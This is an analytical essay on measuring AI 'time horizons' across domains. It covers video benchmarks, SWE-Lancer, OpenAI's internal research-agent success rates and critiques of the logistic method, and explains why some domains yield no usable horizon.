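*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,700 four-choice questions about 900 YouTube videos. A third of the videos last under 2 minutes, a third 4 to 15 minutes and a third 30 to 60 minutes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested. Without subtitles, it answered 81.7% of questions correctly on the short videos, 74.3% on the medium ones and 67.4% on the long ones.

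METR used the length of each video as the human time and extrapolated from these scores. On that extrapolation, Gemini's accuracy would stay at or above 50% until videos were longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, but no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour.

The logistic model reproduces this figure. The short videos average 81 seconds and the long ones 41 minutes, nearly five doublings. Over that range, Gemini's odds of a correct answer fell from 4.5 to 2.1, a slope β of only 0.16. At that slope, the odds would reach 1 after another 4.7 doublings, at a video length of 17 hours.

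Because the slope is so flat, small changes in method change the horizon greatly. For example, METR usually corrects for guessing, which on four-option questions means setting the horizon where a model scores 62.5% instead of 50%. The table shows the results of different versions of the calculation for Gemini 1.5 Pro. One row uses the length of footage a viewer must see to answer, which Fu and colleagues measured on a sample, instead of the length of the whole video.

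| Measure of task length | Horizon without guessing correction | Horizon with guessing correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the video | 17 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Footage needed to answer | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| Length of the video, model also gets subtitles | 5,900 hours | 206 hours |

The same model, answering the same questions, could have a horizon of 43 minutes or eight months of continuous video, and neither figure is a useful estimate of what it can do.

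### METR's exclusion rule

METR excludes a benchmark if more than half of its models have a slope below 0.25, which is a fairly lenient cut-off. At a slope of 0.25, a model's 80% horizon is 1/47 of its 50% horizon, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about two and a half minutes.

Video-MME clearly fails this test. A rough calculation from the scores on short and long videos, with the guessing correction, gives slopes below 0.25 for 11 of the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested. The two exceptions are small open models with low scores. METR also found that the slope weakens as models approach the top of the benchmark, as it did on GPQA.

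The rule cannot exclude a benchmark such as OSWorld, for which METR assumed the slope instead of estimating it, however weak the true relationship is.

### Why a longer video is not a longer task

Video length is a poor measure of human working time. METR points out that a person with an ordinary video player can probably answer a question about a video in much less time than the video runs, by skipping to the relevant part.

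METR suspects that video length has little effect on models' accuracy because questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. The questions in Video-MME average 11.5 words for short videos and 14.5 for long ones. If the number of steps grew in proportion to length, and each step carried the same risk of error, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the long videos would have dropped to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. It scored 67.4%.

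The footage a viewer needs does grow, from a median of 26 seconds for short videos to 165 seconds for medium ones and 891 seconds for long ones. But watching a film for ten more minutes is not the same as making decisions for ten more minutes. Fu and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy on longer videos to more reasoning questions, models' trouble with long inputs, and the fixed number of frames that many models received regardless of video length.

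Fixed frame counts can make a model look worse on long videos even if its understanding is unchanged. *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave models 128 frames from each video, and the videos ran from 10 to 80 minutes. That is one frame every 13 seconds in a video of average length (27 minutes) and one every 38 seconds in an 80-minute video. The relevant passage lasts 19 seconds on average, so in a long video it can fall entirely between two frames. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% on videos of 10 to 20 minutes to 49.4% on those over an hour. On a sample of 296 questions, people who saw only the 128 frames got 59.9% right, while people who could watch the full videos got 90.3%.

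Other settings also affect scores. *Meta-Video* (Jahagirdar, Kukleva et al., 2026) compared Video-MME scores published in different papers for the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They ranged over 19.5 percentage points, which is more than Gemini 1.5 Pro's decline from short videos to long ones.

### METR's check on CG-Bench

Most of a long video is irrelevant to any one question, so METR checked whether the length of the relevant footage was a better predictor. METR could check this on CG-Bench because the benchmark's annotators marked the passages, or clues, that contain each answer.

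METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a 3,000-question version of the benchmark, where it scored 48.7%. Its success rate fell by 0.87 percentage points for each doubling of clue length. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so the data are consistent with no relationship. The estimate corresponds to a slope of about 0.04 in the logistic model. Even the steepest fall in the interval gives a slope of about 0.1, well below METR's cut-off.

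This check covers only one fairly weak model, and clue length isn't the same as human working time, because a person also has to find the clue. Finding it seems to be much of the difficulty for models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini answered 48.3% of questions correctly when given only the clue and 33.4% when given frames from the whole video. People's scores fell only from 92.2% to 90.3%.

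### Results from 2025 and 2026

Results on newer benchmarks differ even in whether accuracy rises or falls with video length. *GLIMPSE* (2025) found that accuracy rose with length, and *LEAP* (2026), which describes a system for finding evidence in long recordings, found the same on one of its benchmarks. *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about very brief events, found a steep fall. *DataVista* (2026), which uses videos that present data, found a moderate fall for GPT-5 that nearly disappeared when the model had subtitles.

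| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on shorter videos | Accuracy on longest videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLIMPSE* | GPT-4o | 42% (under 10 s) | 65% (over 40 s) |
| *DataVista*, no subtitles | GPT-5 | 68% (up to 3 min) | 59% (over 9 min) |
| *DataVista*, with subtitles | GPT-5 | 68% (up to 3 min) | 67% (over 9 min) |
| *Moment-Video* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% (5 to 10 s) | 5% (3 min or more) |

The *Moment-Video* result is the best evidence that video length can matter a great deal. A brief event is harder to find in a longer video, and a model that samples several frames a second still has to pick out the right ones. But the benchmark has few long videos. The score in the longest group was 4.76%, which is what one correct answer out of 21 would give.

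Two other benchmarks support METR's suspicion that steps matter more than minutes. *FCMBench-Video* (2026) tests models on videos of documents. As the videos lengthened from 20 to 60 seconds, models got much worse at counting the documents but stayed about as good at recognising their type. Longer videos contained more documents, and missing a single one makes the count wrong. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) includes sets of four questions that follow the stages of an argument, such as noticing that a character seems to have died, spotting a detail that doesn't fit, and working out why the death was staged. Accuracy fell from the first question to the fourth for all five models analysed, though the video's length didn't change. The later questions were meant to be harder, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the number of steps.

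Human answer times that predicted AI success would overturn METR's conclusion. METR looked for human answer times in 2025 and could not find a readily available source, but it accepts that they might predict difficulty better than video length does. The newer benchmarks report human accuracy instead. *Video-MME-v2* had 50 reviewers answer its questions, and reports that people got 94.9% right. Timing reviewers like these would provide the missing data.

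The closest substitute comes from *VideoOdyssey* (2026), which groups questions by how much continuous footage a viewer must watch. People got 90.7% right on questions that needed less than half a minute of footage and 74.5% on those that needed more than an hour. Questions that need more footage are therefore harder for people too, though *VideoOdyssey* cautions that the footage itself may not be the cause. The drop is also small for a range of nearly seven doublings. It implies a slope below 0.2, so even the human results would fall below METR's cut-off.

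### The price of a freelance job

The horizon measure also failed on SWE-Lancer, even though that benchmark covers software, the domain where the measure usually works best. SWE-Lancer contains over 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), in some jobs the model writes code, from small bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000, and end-to-end tests check the result. In others, it chooses the best of several technical proposals, and the benchmark compares its choice with the hiring manager's.

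The price of a SWE-Lancer job was not significantly correlated with the success of o1, an OpenAI model. METR found this surprising, because SWE-Lancer seems to need much the same skills as other software benchmarks, but offered no explanation. Prices may be a noisy guide to working time, since a client may also pay more for urgent work or for a job that nobody else wants.

Measured human time predicts success well on METR's own software tasks, so the SWE-Lancer result is better evidence against using price as a substitute for time than against horizons in software. Similarly, METR showed that the length of a video, or of its relevant part, does not give a usable horizon, but no one has yet shown that human working time also fails.

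### What to report instead

METR recommends a plain percentage score where a horizon would mislead. A score doesn't require estimating how long people take, and researchers can report how well people do on the same test. On *Video-MME-v2*, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4 and human experts scored 90.7.

Such a score still depends on the scoring rule. *Video-MME-v2* scores its questions in groups of four. In groups that test one skill from several angles, the score is the square of the fraction correct, so two right answers out of four earn 0.25 instead of 0.5. In groups that follow a chain of reasoning, answers after the first mistake earn nothing. Gemini 3 Pro got 66.1% of individual questions right, 29 points behind people. Under the group scoring, the gap is 41 points.

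For paid work, earnings are an alternative to time horizons. On SWE-Lancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the jobs that involved choosing between proposals, which would have earned it about $403,000, or roughly 40% of the money available. METR suggests tracking this percentage of money earned, or the average success rate, ignoring price. A "task value horizon" in dollars would probably be meaningless, because the model is about as likely to fail a cheap job as an expensive one.

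METR also suggests measuring speed, meaning how quickly a system completes work on its own, or uplift, meaning how much more productive it makes people. These may matter more economically when long tasks are no harder than short ones. For instance, if two models answered questions about hour-long recordings equally accurately, one that took ten seconds would be far more useful for searching an archive than one that took ten minutes. Measuring speed or uplift requires data on how fast a model runs and what it costs, which most benchmark leaderboards don't provide.

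A profile of a system's abilities therefore can't consist of horizons alone. The entry for software might be 12 hours, while the one for video would be a score of 49, compared with 91 for people. Converting the video score into a workday or workweek level would require data on how long the tasks take people, which nobody has published.

The video entry would also have to name the benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 75% on the original Video-MME in 2024, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 on its successor. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that Google's models had got worse at understanding video.

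## Research work inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies give agents whatever work needs doing, including tasks that benchmarks leave out because they are hard to score. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for the coding agents their own researchers use at work, grouped by how long each task would take a person. These rates can be used to estimate a time horizon for real jobs. OpenAI's data also show how much success varies between kinds of work in one organisation, even though most of that work would usually count as a single domain.

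OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 6 September. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November.

### How OpenAI estimated success and human time

OpenAI analyzed records of its researchers' ordinary work with agents. For the September report, it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts such records, to assess whether the agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would need, which was estimated rather than timed, and tracked each group's success rate from January to July.

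The September analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not establish, and its chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If, for example, a fifth of the tasks in a group had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the others, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, so the published rates may be weighted towards work that is easy to check.

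OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, whereas METR's agents get no such help.

In November, OpenAI described its success rates as measuring work that agents complete on their own. According to Ramez Naam's November essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, OpenAI had also updated its method by then. The rates reported in September and November therefore don't belong on one trend line, but the November report gives rates for both March and October.

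### A horizon from two points

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two success rates are just enough to fit METR's logistic curve. If the typical task lies in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, the lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. The slope β is then the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

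$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx -0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46$$

The 50% horizon is about a third of a doubling (0.16/0.46) below 2.8 hours, or 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is another three doublings shorter, at about 16 minutes.

These horizons come from fitting a two-parameter logistic curve to only two points. Such a curve always passes exactly through both, so the fit can't show whether the logistic model suits this kind of work. The 80% horizon also lies far below the shorter band, so it is sensitive to small errors in the success rates. The table shows what happens if the rate for the longer band is off by three percentage points.

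| October success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.59 | 2.3 h | 28 min |
| 35% (reported) | 0.46 | 2.2 h | 16 min |
| 38% | 0.33 | 2.0 h | 7 min |

The 50% horizon barely moves, while the 80% horizon changes fourfold.

The same calculation for March gives a slope of 0.69, a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. From March to October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, and the 80% horizon only about every 19 months. Agents' odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.8-fold on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. If the slope had been 0.6 throughout, both horizons would have doubled every three to four months. The estimated growth rates depend heavily on the slope, which the data barely constrain.

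Errors in the estimated human times also flatten the curve, because they put some short tasks in the long band and some long tasks in the short one. If the true lengths of delegated tasks typically vary by two doublings around their average, and the estimates are typically off by one doubling, the measured slope would be about four-fifths of the true slope. The October slope of 0.46 would then correspond to a true slope of about 0.57, close to METR's average of 0.6 for software.

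OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. On the October curve, agents would succeed at about 17% of tasks that take three eight-hour days. OpenAI's claim is therefore compatible with the 2.2-hour horizon, since a system can do some three-day tasks long before it can do half of them.

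### Success by kind of work

The success rates of OpenAI's agents vary much more by kind of work than by task length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data over days or weeks, but at only 35% of those that involved launching such runs. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

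The last column of this table shows the 50% horizon for each rate, calculated with the October slope of 0.46 and the purely illustrative assumption that every task takes a person three hours.

| Kind of work | Success rate | 50% horizon if every task took three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 22 h |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 12 h |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.2 h |
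| Building training and test environments | 29% | 47 min |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 34 min |

On this assumption, the agents would be above the workday level for monitoring and below an hour for inference code.

Differences in task length could explain some of the spread. But with a slope of 0.46, they would explain all of it only if inference tasks took people almost 40 times as long as monitoring tasks. If checking on a training run typically took 15 minutes, the typical piece of inference code would have to take nearly ten hours. With a slope of 0.6, inference tasks would still have to take 16 times as long. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the kind of work matters regardless of length.

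Grouping research tasks into broad categories hides much of the difference in their success rates. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. The gap between the highest and lowest of these is 26 percentage points, compared with 54 between monitoring training runs and writing inference code. Any horizon for "AI research" therefore depends on how finely the work is divided.

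### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues that benchmark charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He accepts that the charts may correctly measure benchmark success, but says that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to score them.

His comparison starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's score for a model's general ability across many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five ECI points, so he can estimate a METR-style horizon for a model METR hasn't measured. He compares these estimates with 80% horizons from the companies' own work, which are about nine minutes at Google and "an adjusted 16 minutes" at OpenAI. The estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, which works out to about six and nine hours.

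Naam took the Google figure from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it gives no growth rate.

Each ratio relies heavily on extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure, the gap would be 15-fold at OpenAI and 27-fold at Google. The companies' newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so Naam has good reason to extrapolate, but the six- and nine-hour figures are predictions of what METR would find.

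A check against METR's November chart gives a similar answer for OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a workweek. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times the 2.2 hours for OpenAI's internal work. With a slope of 0.6, it corresponds to about eight hours at 80% success, which is 29 times the internal horizon of 16 minutes. The gap is wider at 80% because success on OpenAI's internal tasks falls more gradually with length, so agents still fail a fair number of short ones.

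Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. It also fell further behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over the work of improving AI. The scenario's task lengths are now more than 100 times those he finds in real work.

The March and October rates lend his claim some support. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, METR-style 80% horizons should double every 3.7 months, but the estimate for OpenAI's own work, based on the March and October rates, is about 19 months. The 50% horizon on that work grew much faster, doubling in five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. Real work therefore appears to be falling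 behind the benchmark slowly at 50% and much faster at 80%.

### How much of the gap is real

Much of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's working time. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the company's code, a task that METR would call a day's work might count as one hour. Naam mentions that this difference could be up to tenfold but says the gaps he found are larger. The table shows how much of those gaps would remain after allowing for it.

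| How many times longer a newcomer takes | OpenAI's 80% horizon in newcomer time | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 min | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| 5 | 1 h 20 min | 7-fold | 8-fold |
| 10 | 2 h 40 min | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| 18 | 4 h 48 min | 2-fold | 2-fold |

Naam is right that a gap remains after a tenfold correction, but it shrinks from 33-fold to three- or fourfold. At METR's pace, that is seven or eight months of progress instead of about 20.

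The correction may not apply in full. In September, OpenAI described its measure only as "the estimated time a human would take to complete the task". If the classifier's estimates were for a capable outsider, the two sides already measure time in similar ways and the gap remains.

Naam's adjustment also adds uncertainty. He raised OpenAI's horizon to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. If one in ten tasks were impossible for any agent, the success rates on the remaining tasks would be 51% and 39%. The two-point fit would then give a 50% horizon of 3 hours instead of 2.2, and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. Naam's 16 minutes already includes his adjustment, so its match with the unadjusted two-point estimate is a coincidence.

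Naam says that the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions, and the adjustment works against his argument because it narrows the gap at OpenAI. But he describes only OpenAI's figure as adjusted. If Google's nine minutes is a raw figure, the ratios of 33 and 41 don't show that Google's agents are further behind their benchmark scores than OpenAI's are.

This trend is harder to interpret than METR's because staff change which tasks they delegate, while METR gives each new model the same tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks for their agents. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and staff at first delegated only inference tasks. If monitoring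 then grew to 39% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI did find that the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August.

Staff may also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide real progress. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Longer tasks alone wouldn't lower the success rate within a length band, but harder tasks of the same length would. The slow growth that Naam observed at 80% could therefore come partly from researchers delegating harder tasks. OpenAI could separate agent progress from changes in delegation by giving old and new agents the same sample of real tasks.

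In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. This helps keep a benchmark from saturating, but it means the tasks do not represent a normal working day. They leave out many of the small jobs common in real work, including some that agents fail for lack of context.

Single-attempt success rates may also understate what researchers get from agents. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at once. Four independent attempts at a task with a 46% success rate would produce at least one success 91% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because agents fail some tasks on every attempt, as METR found with GPT-5, and someone has to identify a successful attempt.

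The researchers value the agents more than a two-hour time horizon might suggest. In an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Median spending on agents reached $2,400 per researcher per day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from about half a workday in May, but this running time doesn't indicate their time horizon.

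### Work that needs judgment

The classifier could judge success on tasks such as monitoring a run because it could check the result. But much of research consists of decisions that nobody can check soon afterwards, such as which idea to pursue. METR added a few tasks involving such decisions to its November 2026 update.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR to use. METR researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. Still, METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

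The summary above Faisal's article says that no model cleared METR's bar on judgment-heavy work, but the article itself reports a "borderline above" rating for Opus 5.5. Both can be true if the bar represents a decent attempt and an evaluation has to be better than that to be useful. On that reading, models improved considerably within a year but had not yet produced a design that METR would use.

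In another task, from November, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. That task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, was one of five in the evaluation and uses a data set of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). The November task may use the same data. Existing ratings make judgment easier to test, because researchers can compare a model's scores with them instead of assessing new writing each time. But these tasks only test how well models judge other people's arguments, which may be easier than producing a good one.

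Neither task gives a horizon. The logistic model needs a pass or a fail on many tasks of different lengths, and METR has only a few judgment tasks. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" could count as a pass or a fail depending on where someone puts the bar. Even if models had failed 20 out of 20 attempts at designing an evaluation, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If each design took a researcher a workweek, the horizon could then be as long as about five hours, assuming a slope of 0.6 in the logistic model.

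Matt Putz, a co-author of METR's update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are by nature much harder to study, "and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist due to take up a post at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended work.

OpenAI asked its researchers where their ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas and said the models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training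 and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

These are recollections from people inside the company about a handful of ideas, with no success rate or human completion time. Staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking. One pretraining researcher still expected to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

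## How much of the difference between domains is real

In the cases so far, 50% horizons range from 17 minutes to about a workweek, and several domains have no horizon. The table gives the latest usable figure for each, the source of the human times, and whether researchers measured or assumed the slope β.

| Domain | Date | 50% horizon, or why there is none | Doubling time | Source of human times | Slope β |
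|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (METR's suite) | February 2026 | 12 h (interval 5 to 66 h) | 131 days since 2023 | Timed contractors, but estimates for most tasks over 8 h | Measured |
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | 2025 | Between about 50 and 200 min | About 3 months | Estimates from the length of the exam | Measured |
| Project Euler | June 2026 | 4.3 h | About 75 days | The five fastest solvers | Measured |
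| Science questions (GPQA) | 2025 | None for the strongest models, which did hardly worse on longer questions | 2 to 6 months | Experts' estimates | Measured |
| Computer use | June 2026 | 17 to 20 min | About 4.4 months | Timed students, then annotators' estimates for longer tasks | Assumed to be 0.6 |
| Driving (Tesla) | June 2026 | 18 to 34 h | 12 to 16 months | Distance at assumed speeds | Not needed |
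| Video questions | 2024 | None, because length barely predicts success | None | Length of the video | Measured, about 0.16 |
| Unsolved mathematics | August 2026 | None, because nobody had solved the problems | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's own research work | October 2026 | 2.2 h | About 5 months | An AI classifier's estimates | 0.46, from two points |
| Judgment tasks | November 2026 | None, because METR has too few tasks | None | None | None |

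The software row leaves out the newer figure of about a workweek, from November 2026. Faisal reports that software horizons were then doubling every 3.6 months. The Tesla row counts hours without a safety takeover and describes a system that can only drive, so it doesn't mean that driving is ahead of programming.

### Lags and widening gaps

If horizons in two domains double at the same pace, their ratio stays fixed, and one domain trails the other by a fixed amount of calendar time. For a ratio *G* and a doubling time *D*, that delay is

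$$\text{lag} = D\,\log_2 G$$

In 2025, METR found that horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter than those for software, or 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use lags software by 23 months, which is close to METR's own description of about two years. METR's other figures for the ratio, 40 and 100, give lags of 21 and 27 months, so the lag varies much less than the ratio.

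In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a computer-use horizon of 17 to 20 minutes. On Lee's list of software horizons, GPT-4 had 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had 40 minutes in December 2024. If the software horizon grew exponentially between those dates, it passed 18 minutes around May 2024, about 25 months before the computer-use horizon did. That lag was almost the same as it had been more than a year earlier.

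If horizons double at different paces, the ratio itself grows. With doubling times *D*₁ and *D*₂ in months, it changes every year by a factor of

$$2^{\,12/D_1 \,-\, 12/D_2}$$

| Faster domain | Slower domain | Yearly change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software, every 4 months | Tesla driving, every 20 months (METR, 2025) | 5.3-fold |
| Software, every 4 months | Tesla driving, every 12 months (data to June 2026) | 4-fold |
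| Project Euler, every 75 days | Software, every 131 days | 4.2-fold |
| Software, every 131 days | Computer use, every 4.4 months | 1.04-fold |

On METR's 2025 figures, software horizons grow eightfold a year and Tesla's about 1.5-fold. The ratio between them grows about fivefold in one year and 28-fold in two, so no fixed factor can convert one to the other. The ratio between Project Euler and software horizons may be changing almost as quickly, even though the same models are strong in both domains. However, the 75-day doubling time for Project Euler comes from only seven record-setting models.

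Software and computer use are the only pair in the table for which a fixed factor might work, but the estimate that their ratio grows by a factor of 1.04 a year is uncertain. METR's interval for the software doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. At 107 days, the ratio would grow by about 60% a year, and at 161 days it would shrink by about a quarter a year. If the slope in computer use were 1 instead of 0.6, the ratio would more than double every year.

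METR also had too few domains with short horizons to know whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. A lag can last almost two decades even between tasks that look alike, since a chess program surpassed the best human players in 1997 but Go programs did so only in 2016. A domain can also close much of a gap faster than a steady doubling time would predict. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that general-purpose models matched or beat specially trained systems on many robot benchmarks within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release.

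### What could be an artefact

The human times behind these figures come from very different people, from METR's contractors to the five fastest solvers on Project Euler. The times for SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark in METR's comparison, are estimates of how long an engineer who already knows the code would take. METR adjusted the times for mathematics and computer use to allow for failed human attempts, but did not adjust those for software.

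The next table applies several possible distortions, one at a time, to METR's 2025 ratio of 50. The lags are based on one doubling every four months.

| Change | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 23 months |
| Software times also count failed human attempts | 64 to 74 | 24 to 25 months |
| The slope in computer use is 1 or 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 41 or 80 | 21 or 25 months |
| Software testers were 5 to 18 times slower than people as practised as the OSWorld students | 3 to 10 | 6 to 13 months |

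Only the last change makes a large difference. It assumes that daily practice with menus and windows gives people an advantage similar to the one METR found for maintainers of METR's code over outside contractors. Nobody has tested this assumption, so the result is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Even then, some of the lag would remain. The human reference could plausibly account for half of the gap between software and computer use, while the other distortions account for little of it.

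The software half of the ratio also had a weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite took people between one and four hours. The software horizon in the 2025 comparison, about 100 minutes, fell in that range. If that estimate were off by a factor of two, the lag would change by four months.

Assuming the same slope everywhere also hides real differences. Success rates fall much more steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's suite. METR had assumed that hard LiveCodeBench problems take five times as long as easy ones, 40 minutes versus 8. The slopes would match only if the hard problems took about 40 times as long, which METR considered unlikely.

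When slopes differ, the ratio between two domains' horizons depends on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software suite and 3.4 hours on Project Euler, a ratio of about 3.5. If the software slope is 0.6, its 80% horizon on the software suite would be about 2.4 hours. On Project Euler, 80% horizons are two to three times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts its 80% horizon there between 1.1 and 1.7 hours. The ratio at 80% would then be between 1.4 and 2.1.

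Extrapolating beyond the tested tasks is less of a concern for this ratio than for video or GPQA, because the short and long OSWorld tasks gave nearly the same horizons in 2026.

The scaffold, the software around the model, is another source of error because leaderboards mix results from different scaffolds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the model does. GPT-5's Project Euler horizon rose 2.5-fold inside an agent scaffold. If horizons double every four months, a 2.5-fold difference between two domains would look like a five-month lag.

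The choice of benchmarks probably makes domains look more alike than they are. METR says benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. It also says developers may favour domains where they expect progress soon, which would bias the comparison towards fast growth. METR's nine benchmarks test almost none of the key skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

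METR could not tell whether AI time horizons on real work trail those on benchmarks by a constant factor or grow at a different rate. At 50% success, the OpenAI data that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* look more like a lag than the widening gap he sees in them.

### Equal ratios are not equal steps

Even exact horizons would leave a problem with statements such as "50 times shorter". METR's logistic model assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve *f*:

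$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is a system's ability, and *f* gives the typical difficulty for AI of a task that takes people time *t*. All systems share the same *f*, which can be nonlinear but never decreases. In a fuller version of the model, the difficulty of individual tasks varies around *f*, and related tasks tend to vary in the same direction.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was a quirk of the data by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both their models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the horizon estimates for some of these systems moved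 outside METR's published 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Because of this flat stretch, equal ratios of horizons are not equal gains in ability, so the same ratio between two domains' horizons can reflect a larger or smaller difference in ability. The next table shows how far apart two *software* systems would be if they had the horizons that METR and later researchers found for software and computer use.

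| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon (software) | 100 min | 12 h |
| Shorter horizon (computer use) | 2 min | 18 min |
| Ratio | 50 | 40 |
| Doublings between them | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Doublings outside the flat stretch | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The ratio fell slightly, but the gap in software difficulty nearly tripled, because in 2025 most of the gap was in a range of task lengths where extra minutes add little difficulty.

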